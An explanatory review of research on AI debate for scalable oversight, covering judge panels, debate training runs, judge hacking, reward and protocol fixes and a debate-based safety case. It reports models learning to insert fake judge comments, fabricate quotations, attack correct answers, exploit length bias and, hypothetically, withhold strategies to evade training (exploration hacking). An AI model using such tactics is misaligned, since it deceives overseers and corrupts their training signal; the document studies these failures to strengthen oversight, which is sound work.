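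This was not true of every model. When told to hold the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20% after a debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. The judges were told to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so some of these differences may come from how each model interpreted the instructions.

### Whether a jury does better

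A panel of judges could protect against individual biases if its members don't all share them. Voudouris and colleagues argue for diverse juries for this reason. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists open questions about panels, including whether raters should discuss their answers and whether confident raters should count for more.

Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' answers into group votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. When they weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are the largest gains in the experiment, but the voting itself contributed little. Individual judges in the same data reached 61.3%, so the majority vote was about one point better and the weighted vote four. The groups started low partly because majority voting lowers accuracy when most members are wrong.

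Weighting verdicts by judges' confidence works if confident judges are more often right. They were in this experiment, where verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But in Liu's detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A developer would need to know which pattern applies, and debaters might learn to win by making judges overconfident.

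Discussion among human judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked in groups and 62.2% afterwards. When people deliberated with two AI judges, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Discussion did make some AI panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned a true belief and others a false one, had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = 0.022). Most of the drop occurred in panels where the majority held the true belief. Even when consensus wasn't required, a judge in the minority was three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. In panels without that requirement, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the right answer 18% of the time. Increasing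 the number of judges from three to seven brought no significant improvement.

Panels of seven different judges did better, with accuracy rising from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion (*p* = 0.006). Judges in the minority were more likely to adopt the right answer than to abandon it. Carro and colleagues varied both the judges' underlying models and their demographic personas, so either could explain the improvement. They tested voting only on single-model panels, where a shared bias is hardest to outvote.

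## What happens when debaters are trained to win

A panel of judges can't outvote a bias that most of them share, and training gives a debater thousands of chances to find one.

### One step of training

In the 2026 training runs at Google DeepMind, a single model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. One step of training works roughly like this:

1. The program draws a batch of questions. For each question it picks at random which turn to train, such as the proposer's answer or the critic's reply.
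2. The model writes any earlier turns once. At the chosen turn it writes several alternative versions, and each version continues to the end of its own debate. Such a complete attempt is called a rollout.
3. The judge reads each debate and votes. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is the rest.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the versions that earned more and less likely to write the others. The judge stays the same.

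Many training algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average reward for the same question. The made-up figures below show four answers to one question, with the judge's votes converted into rewards.

| Proposer's answer | Reward, mild critic | Difference from average | Reward, harsh critic | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clear | 0.875 | +0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Right, unclear | 0.75 | +0.125 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
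| Wrong, subtle error | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Wrong, obvious error | 0.375 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

With the harsh critic, every answer gets three fewer of the eight votes, but each reward differs from the average by the same amount as before, so the proposer learns just as much. If the critic won every vote, all four rewards would be 0 and the proposer would learn nothing.

### The first gains, on hidden stories

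*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. An attempt at Anthropic the year before had found no significant gain. In the 2024 study, each debater defended a different answer to a question about a story that the judge could not see. The debating model was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4 and then practised against itself.

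At each turn, the debater in training wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. With two turns per debater, this produced four endings. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side across the endings that followed from it, so training did not require knowing which side was correct.

The team used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. Ordinary DPO records only which output won. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the model should favour the first speech:

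target = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two speeches. If the judge's confidence averages 70% after one speech and 50% after the other, the target is 80%. If the averages are 52% and 50%, the target is 53%, so the pair has little effect.

This method needs a judge whose confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. The researchers therefore trained it beforehand on human verdicts from the earlier story experiments. The trained judge was more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy better.

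During the final round of training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, winning about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultants seemed to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speech repeated ones from their first. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the speeches without any special training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the original judge.

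Replies between debaters did little to improve the judge's accuracy. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 75% of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, compared with 77% in debates and 68% with one consultant. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge seeing the evidence for both sides.

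The judge in this study was a more capable model than the debaters and lacked only the story.

### Critics that attack right answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) let the proposer choose its own answer, so they could also measure whether training improved its answers. Copies of the model Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the debates. In the short version, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the long version, the proposer could then defend its solution, and the critic replied again.

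The team compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge saw only the proposer's solution, and in the other, the reward was based on the true answers. The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate led to accuracy between that of the two other methods, as the team had hoped. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, all four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could classify almost every solution correctly from the start.

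But the verdicts became less accurate. After the first 50 steps of training on long debates, the weak judge increasingly rejected right answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, for example by calling it an incomplete proof. In long debates it would first agree that the solution seemed correct and then call it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

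Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules. The critic could gain only by getting the proposer's answer rejected, so it got no reward for admitting that a right answer was right. The critic also always spoke last. The proposer probably kept improving because right answers still earned more than wrong ones, as in the table above.

How much debate adds is uncertain, because the published curves come from a single random seed and the team worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the proposer alone. The team also had not yet tested a critic that doesn't learn, so the runs don't show whether training the critic was necessary.

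### Is an untrained critic enough?

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 without training any models. It used best-of-N, the method Khan's team had used to select persuasive arguments, but applied it to each role separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500. Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model, then estimated how likely each solution was to be right, given the debate about it.

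The group could strengthen the critic by giving more weight to the critiques that hurt a solution most, and strengthen the proposer by favouring the solutions that held up best. These invented figures show when a stronger critic matters:

| Solution | Judge's estimate after each of three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Wrong, obvious flaw | 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
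| Wrong, hidden flaw | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

The solution with the hidden flaw has the highest average estimate, so it wins against an ordinary critic. The right solution wins against the strongest critic, because each solution is then judged by its lowest estimate. An ordinary critic would be enough if there were no hidden flaw. A stronger critic can also do harm if one of its critiques of the right solution is wrong but convincing.

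The tests covered programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof. The main results come from 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. With no critic involved, when the group selected the solutions that the judge rated highest, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the puzzles. Accuracy fell on the programming problems, even though the judge rated the selected solutions higher.

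Adding an ordinary critic generally improved accuracy and reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. A rebuttal helped further with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. Strengthening the critic or the rebuttals made no significant difference overall. On programming and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the proposer a similar amount of extra thinking, so its benefit there didn't come only from the extra text. On the proofs, the extra thinking helped more.

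A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, where it could find an input that made the program fail. One program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. In one critique, the critic tried a centre with two neighbours and wrongly concluded that the program's answer, 6, was right. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

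The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbour, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other. So the stronger critique had found a case on which the program fails, and the verdict was right, but the critique's own calculation was also wrong. Selection kept this critique because it influenced the judge. On another of the ten problems, even the strongest critic found no failing input, and strengthening the critic lowered accuracy.

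Arcadia Alignment can't rule out that training the critic helps, because the results were too noisy to show small effects. A follow-up comment on the study reports that sampling many critiques and averaging the judge's estimates helped a lot. Concentrating on the most damaging critiques added little, except in programming debates with rebuttals.

Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't reproduce how a model in training learns a trick on one question and then uses it on others.

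*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains a model to deal with objections without training the objector. The model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, rules on that argument and answers again. Training applies only to the answering turns, so the model isn't rewarded for making misleading objections. But the reward comes from comparing answers and rulings with a known correct answer, so the method doesn't help with tasks without an answer key.

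### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic together on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it. Only one comparison run used an answer key to provide the reward.

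| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate's 2.1-point advantage over RLAIF is 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on true answers. The team's analysis puts the chance that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but this overstates the certainty because the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures combine three RLAIF runs, four debate runs with slightly different settings and one run trained on true answers.

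Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so can't stop training there. The correlation between verdicts and truth fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. In a slower run, the model would probably take longer to start hacking the judge. It is less clear that slower training explains the higher peak.

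Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the proposer did not insert fake comments, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

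The team also tried two ways to prevent hacking without a critic. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, because its choice depended on things other than correctness. Making the proposer write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell more steeply.

The DeepMind team checked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had warned of by matching each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. They saw no clear cycles. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training, and the proposer after about 40%.

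Hacking may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. For the model trained to convince the judge, the gap in reward between new and familiar problems grew only slightly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a weakness in the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical technique solves only some of them. A small number of questions on which hacking increases the reward could then affect the model's behaviour on all the others.

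### A critic instructed to be honest

In most of these runs, the team told the critic that it was an honest broker whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost." They asked it to confirm right solutions and to criticise only errors that changed the answer. They also tried asking the critic for the strongest evidence against the proposer.

Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same under both sets of instructions. It had learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, and to quibble about the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. Quibbling seldom won a majority of votes, but it sometimes won a few, and it scored better than conceding.

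In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a motivated defence lawyer who defends a client whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks improve the proposer's answers, because the developer will use only those answers after training. But someone who used the debate itself to settle a question would have to read any lies the critic told.

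### Word limits

A dishonest critic can also stop the proposer from learning if it nearly always persuades the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques became much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long texts. The proposer's accuracy may have collapsed because right and wrong solutions were losing almost equally often.

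The team responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique ran over. The critic could still reason privately at any length before writing. The proposer's accuracy was similar under all three limits and stayed stable even at 150 words, when the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate.

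Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters. A 150-word limit also affects honest criticism, since a subtle error in a long proof may take more words than that to explain. The judge could then miss an error that the critic had found.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The DeepMind team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge faster than it had hacked the ordinary one. Adding a critique helped, and letting the proposer reply to it helped more. With both, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the ordinary judge and a critique. A reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

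The arguments got worse. The critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and accused the critic, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw a reply. The team sees this as tentative evidence for longer debates, but admits it had hoped for better behaviour from both debaters.

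In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and it sometimes revealed this by mentioning the instruction. As training continued, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because right answers won more votes. Its peak accuracy was similar to that in the ordinary runs.

A critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge, by contrast, kept inventing arithmetic errors. The judge kept believing it, and the verdicts were worse as a result. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. Training thus removed dishonesty only when it lost votes. Kenton and colleagues describe these tests as relatively mild, because the dishonesty came from a prompt rather than from earlier training.

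### When the truth is hard to get across

The team also trained a critic with the answer key, while keeping the proposer unchanged. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the reward depended on its own classifications, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. The model therefore had trouble using what it could learn about the solutions to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or changed its first assessment too rarely.

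An inconsistent judge is also a concern in theory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* finds that somewhat noisy feedback from the judge may disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what the model learns. It also finds that learning can be worse when the debaters are opponents than when they cooperate.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary DeepMind runs, training with a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF and sometimes did worse, and the team infers that both roles must be trained together. Arcadia Alignment, using best-of-N, found that an ordinary critic was enough on most questions. Over many training steps, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic or judge overlooks, which it can't do under best-of-N. This could explain the difference, but neither result is firm enough to settle whether the critic needs training.

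### Why the two mathematics studies differ

The judge became less reliable as the critic learned in the runs by Wells and colleagues, but stayed reliable for much longer in the main DeepMind runs. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B, the model Wells and colleagues trained, could already solve most of its training problems, and its judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of the model's reasoning, which left it room to improve. The DeepMind model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to find errors.

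How often solutions are correct could affect what a critic learns. If most are correct, the critic soon runs out of real errors to report and can win more votes only by attacking correct work. On harder problems, where more solutions are wrong, it can also win more votes by getting better at finding mistakes.

The rules and judges differed too. Wells's critics could write up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, several times the DeepMind limits. Their main judge was a small model that was swayed by emotive language, while DeepMind's ordinary judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step. Letting the critic speak last can't be the whole explanation, because the main DeepMind runs did that too.

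The results are therefore less contradictory than they seem. When the DeepMind team removed the word limit or weakened the judge, its critics also won votes with unfounded attacks. The main runs show that restrictions and a competent judge can limit this tendency, at least on mathematics problems with definite answers. The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which restriction or condition mattered most.

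The proposer's accuracy rose in Wells's runs despite the hacking. It collapsed in DeepMind's runs without word limits, probably because the critic won almost every debate.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Their test doesn't establish whether the gap between the two models matters or only the judge's quality, because weakening the judge changed both.

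Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two. The experiments had no critic. Models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems, and a frozen judge supplied the reward. Twelve combinations of model and judge made it possible to compare similar gaps with different judges. The extent of hacking was

(share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) ÷ (1 − share accepted at the start).

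The score is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest possible increase. It is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before training and 1 if it accepts all of them. For example, a Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and 86% later, which gives a score of about 0.8.

The table shows six of the combinations. The third column is the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

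| Judge | Model in training | Judge's discrimination | Steps until hacking reached 0.5 (estimate) | Hacking late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 74% | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 84% | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 89% | 192 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 87% | 90 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 84% | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 83% | 25 | 0.85 |

The second and fourth rows are the main test of whether the size gap between the judge and the model it supervises determines how quickly hacking develops. The 3B judge in the second row had about six times as many parameters as the model it supervised, and the 7B judge in the fourth row had about five times as many. Hacking reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner with the 3B judge, but it should have taken at least as long if the size gap determined the speed. Across all twelve combinations, judges that were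 better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less deeply hacked (a rank correlation of −0.69).

A judge's size alone is a poor predictor of its discrimination after training. With the same model, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with discrimination from 0.37 to 0.85, depending on their model family, though they had varied much less before training. Wang also tested whether measurements taken before training could predict how three new judges would fare, but the results were inconclusive.

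Accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the combinations, although the judges' approval rose wherever Wang recorded it. With the weakest OLMo judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept every answer. Judges also made mistakes on outputs that looked normal. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted a fluent solution that was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

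With only twelve combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the gap. The judge was also at least as large as the model in all but one combination, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges that are less capable than the model. A critic that pointed out the faulty sum would have given the judge an easy claim to check, but a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejected an answer would also have looked for objections to correct answers.

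## Changing the rewards, the rules and the judge

Critics trained with zero-sum rewards learn to object even to correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues could not prevent this by instructing them to be honest. Researchers have therefore studied changes to how the critic is rewarded, when each debater speaks and how the judge decides. Some of these changes would give debaters a reason to examine an answer fairly, while others leave them as advocates and limit how much they can mislead the judge.

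### Fining the critic for an unfounded objection

The obvious fix is to penalize the critic for baseless objections. Suppose the proposer's answer is correct. The critic earns 1 if the judge rejects the answer and 0 if the judge accepts it, and the judge always accepts an answer that the critic concedes. The penalty is 1. The table uses invented figures to show how the critic's average reward depends on how often its objection fools the judge.

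| What the critic does | Fools the judge 30% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes, under any rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Objects, zero-sum reward | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Objects, the judge imposes the fine | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Objects, a separate checker catches 80% of unfounded objections | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Without a penalty, debaters always benefit from objecting. If the judge imposes the penalty, it can punish only the objections it sees through, so those that fool it go unpunished. Training can still find the kinds of objection that succeed more than half the time, and using them still increases a debater's reward on average.

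A larger fine doesn't solve the problem. To deter an objection that fools the judge 90% of the time, the fine would have to exceed 9, which would deter honest critics too. If the answer is wrong and the judge recognises a sound objection 80% of the time, the critic averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it does better by not objecting.

The fine, which is only a proposal so far, therefore needs someone other than the judge who can recognise an unfounded objection. The proposer knows its own solution and has a reason to check objections to it, but it would gain by calling every objection unfounded, and the judge would then have to settle that dispute too. An answer key would settle it, but a developer who had one wouldn't need a debate.

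### A critic for the critic

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write mathematical proofs while a separate model, the verifier, checks them. This is not a debate, because no model is rewarded for getting a proof rejected. The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

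This reward discouraged the verifier from inventing flaws in sound proofs, since marking them down reduced its reward. But the verifier still earned the full reward when it correctly scored a proof 0 but cited a flaw that didn't exist.

Shao and colleagues closed this gap with another model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems listed in the verifier's report exist and justify its score. Mathematicians graded a set of reports, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to match those grades. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with worthless reasons received no reward. The average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, so part of the rise may have come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly.

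Adding another model helps because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues relied on this to score new proofs automatically. The verifier wrote several reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a problem several times. A proof received a low score only if enough of the reports giving that score were confirmed, and full marks only if no reported problem was confirmed. The team discarded unclear cases or passed them to mathematicians. This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team found that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement.

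The researchers also rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work honestly. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it together, it tended to claim success even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They then based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A worthless proof presented as perfect scores 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws scores 0.24, and a sound proof assessed as sound scores 1. A debater in a zero-sum game would gain nothing by admitting such flaws.

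All of this depends on the grades that mathematicians gave the first proofs and reports. For questions that nobody can grade, a developer would have to train the meta-verifier on other questions and hope that its skill carries over. A frozen meta-verifier would also be another judge that a model could hack.

### Paying critics to be right

A critic can also earn its reward by being right, whether that means agreeing or objecting. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains a critic that reads several models' answers to a question and then gives its own. The main part of its training signal is

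2 × (critic's accuracy − average accuracy of the answers it read).

The critic gets 1.5 if it is right when only a quarter of the other answers are. When three quarters of the other answers are right, it gets 0.5 for being right and −1.5 for being wrong. So it gains most by correcting a mistaken majority and loses most by contradicting a correct one.

Other methods make the models cooperate. In *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), one model writes several solutions, reads two that differ and then writes a final answer. Training rewards correct answers in both rounds. *ACC-Debate* (2024) trains an answering model and a critic as a team. Cooperation removes the incentive to defeat a partner, but the two 2026 methods calculate their rewards from known answers. They can teach models to criticise well on school mathematics, for example, but they can't calculate a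 reward for a research plan, which has no known answer.

A critic with the right motive still has to persuade the judge, and the critic that Kenton's team trained with the answer key learned to do this only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that getting a judge to adopt the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. Their rules made it harder still, because the judge ruled on the final answer and not on the reasoning. Finding a false step doesn't show that the answer is wrong, so someone may have to solve the whole problem again. Shao's verifier grades the reasoning, so finding one serious error is enough to fault a solution.

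Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and hope to reach a compromise by training with a mixed reward. If the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if their answer is wrong.

If the gain and the loss are the same size, objecting to a correct answer raises the critic's expected reward only if it fools the judge more than half the time. The critic therefore has a reason to be fair as long as the judge gets most disputes right. But debaters who agree on a wrong answer lose nothing unless the judge notices the error without a critic's help. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards for honesty in 2018 because of this kind of collusion. Elasky's team has tested its format only with prompted models, so nobody knows what models would learn from training under the mixed reward.

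### Taking away the last word

The critics that Wells and colleagues trained sometimes saved their attack for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Competitive debating has rules against this. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former school debater, describes the ones used in American policy debate. Each side first sets out its case in long speeches, and the other side cross-examines the speaker after each one. Nobody may introduce a new argument in the shorter speeches that follow, and the side defending the proposition speaks both first and last.

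A judge applying this rule would ignore even a real flaw if the critic first mentioned it at the end. The rule also conflicts with the idea of settling a large question by exploring one branch of it. Ethan Elasky points out in a reply to the post that if debaters must present their whole case at the start, debate can settle only questions whose full argument fits into a speech. This restricts debate to the complexity class MA, as obfuscated arguments do.

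The debaters could also write their closing statements simultaneously, so that neither can adapt to the other's. But both can still save their best argument for the end, where nobody will answer it, so Elasky would combine this rule with a limit on new arguments. Arnesen and colleagues used simultaneous speeches throughout with trained debaters, and Elasky's team did the same with prompted ones. Since all the debates in both studies worked this way, the results don't show how much the rule contributed. The rule also can't remove the critic's other advantage, which is that it reads the solution before choosing how to attack it. Kenton and colleagues consider this advantage important.

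Barnes and colleagues suggested letting a debater give up part of its reward for another round. Suppose a critic's last speech cuts the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer from 70% to 40%, and a reply would restore it to 70%. If the proposer gives up 0.1 of its reward for another round, it gains 0.2 overall. A critic that expects this has little reason to save its attack for the last speech. But if the judge would believe the attack whatever the proposer said, the proposer has no reason to request another round, and the tactic still works.

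Each of these rules limits advocacy without rewarding fairness, and AI debaters may learn in training to get around them, as people have. Many policy debaters speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. David Africa, who won a major international debating tournament, recalls in a comment on the post that debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them. He thinks human debating reveals more about how AI debate could fail than about its promise.

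### Training the judge and letting debates end undecided

The critic's motives would matter much less if the judge were reliable enough. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, if the judge rules correctly and both debaters know how it will rule, the proposer's best strategy is always to give the true answer. A critic that only wants to win then in effect argues in good faith, because nothing else will help it win.

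In 2023, Anthropic and researchers at New York University began a programme that tried to train such a judge. Two debaters each defend an assigned answer, with no rules on how they must argue, and the judge reads the whole exchange instead of ruling on one disputed step. The developer trains the judge on questions with known answers while the debaters learn to win through self-play. A debate can also end undecided, which is meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments.

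Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the programme, said that a judge should stay at 50–50 unless a debater has made a complete case, even if one debater has answered every point and argued much better than the other. Bowman accepts that many debates will end at 50–50, provided that the judge is right when it does decide.

The debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence. If each debater earns the judge's confidence in its own answer minus the judge's confidence in the other, a judge who is 75% sure of one answer gives its debater 0.5 and the other −0.5, and an undecided judge gives both 0. A dishonest debater can no longer win just because nobody can find the flaw in its argument. But it may still gain by confusing the judge. If the judge is 80% sure of the other side, the debater would get −0.6, and it can raise this to 0 by complicating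 the dispute until the judge is undecided. The judge then avoids a false verdict but doesn't learn the truth. In Kenton's preliminary training runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than RLAIF.

Anthropic's experiments tested only part of this design. The debater and the judge both started as versions of Claude 2. As in Khan's experiments, the questions were about stories the judge couldn't read, and quotations were verified. In earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The judge had to pick one of the two answers, so no debate could end undecided.

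The team trained the models on 1,586 questions and tested them on another 500. The team also gave a second judge the same training but showed it only the questions and the two possible answers.

| Training steps | Accuracy of the judge that read the arguments | Accuracy of the judge that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Only the judge that read the arguments improved, so it had probably become better at assessing arguments rather than just learning which answers tend to be right. Each figure averages over debaters of many strengths. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. When one debater was stronger than the other, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which one had the right answer, although less so for the fully trained judge than for earlier versions.

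Anthropic's researchers also outlined a harder test, in which a developer would train the judge on some tasks, freeze it, and continue training the debaters on a new kind of task. The programme depends on the judge's skill carrying over to new tasks, because a developer can train a judge only where somebody knows the answers. The 2023 experiments used a single task and didn't test this.

Practice didn't make human judges reliable either. Judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues trained for months, but Bowman reports that they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. A member of his audience worried that debaters would learn to hide their mistakes in the judges' blind spots. Bowman replied that the judges could be a small, heavily trained group, and that a careful judge will probably stop falling for a fallacy after being fooled by it several times. He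 conceded that "none of this works" if some blind spots can't be removed by any training.

Another listener asked why debate shouldn't work like peer review, in which authors defend what they believe and reviewers don't have to oppose them. Bowman answered that peer review relies on authors meaning what they say. A developer can't assume that a model allowed to choose its side will choose the one with the best evidence, so he thinks a better comparison is a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

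### From a well-played game to an honest system

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
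2. When the debaters play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share doesn't grow once the system is in use, because the debates and the training continue.
4. A system that is wrong so rarely cannot cause unacceptable harm in its setting.

The first step fails if a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, so that people don't learn about it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to rule it out, but suggests several tests. In one, the developer freezes the proposer and trains the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer probably wasn't avoiding better strategies. A fall would be harder to interpret, since the critic might just have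 learned to hack the judge.

In the second step, the developer can't check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each line of argument. The developer must show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure is nearly always right.

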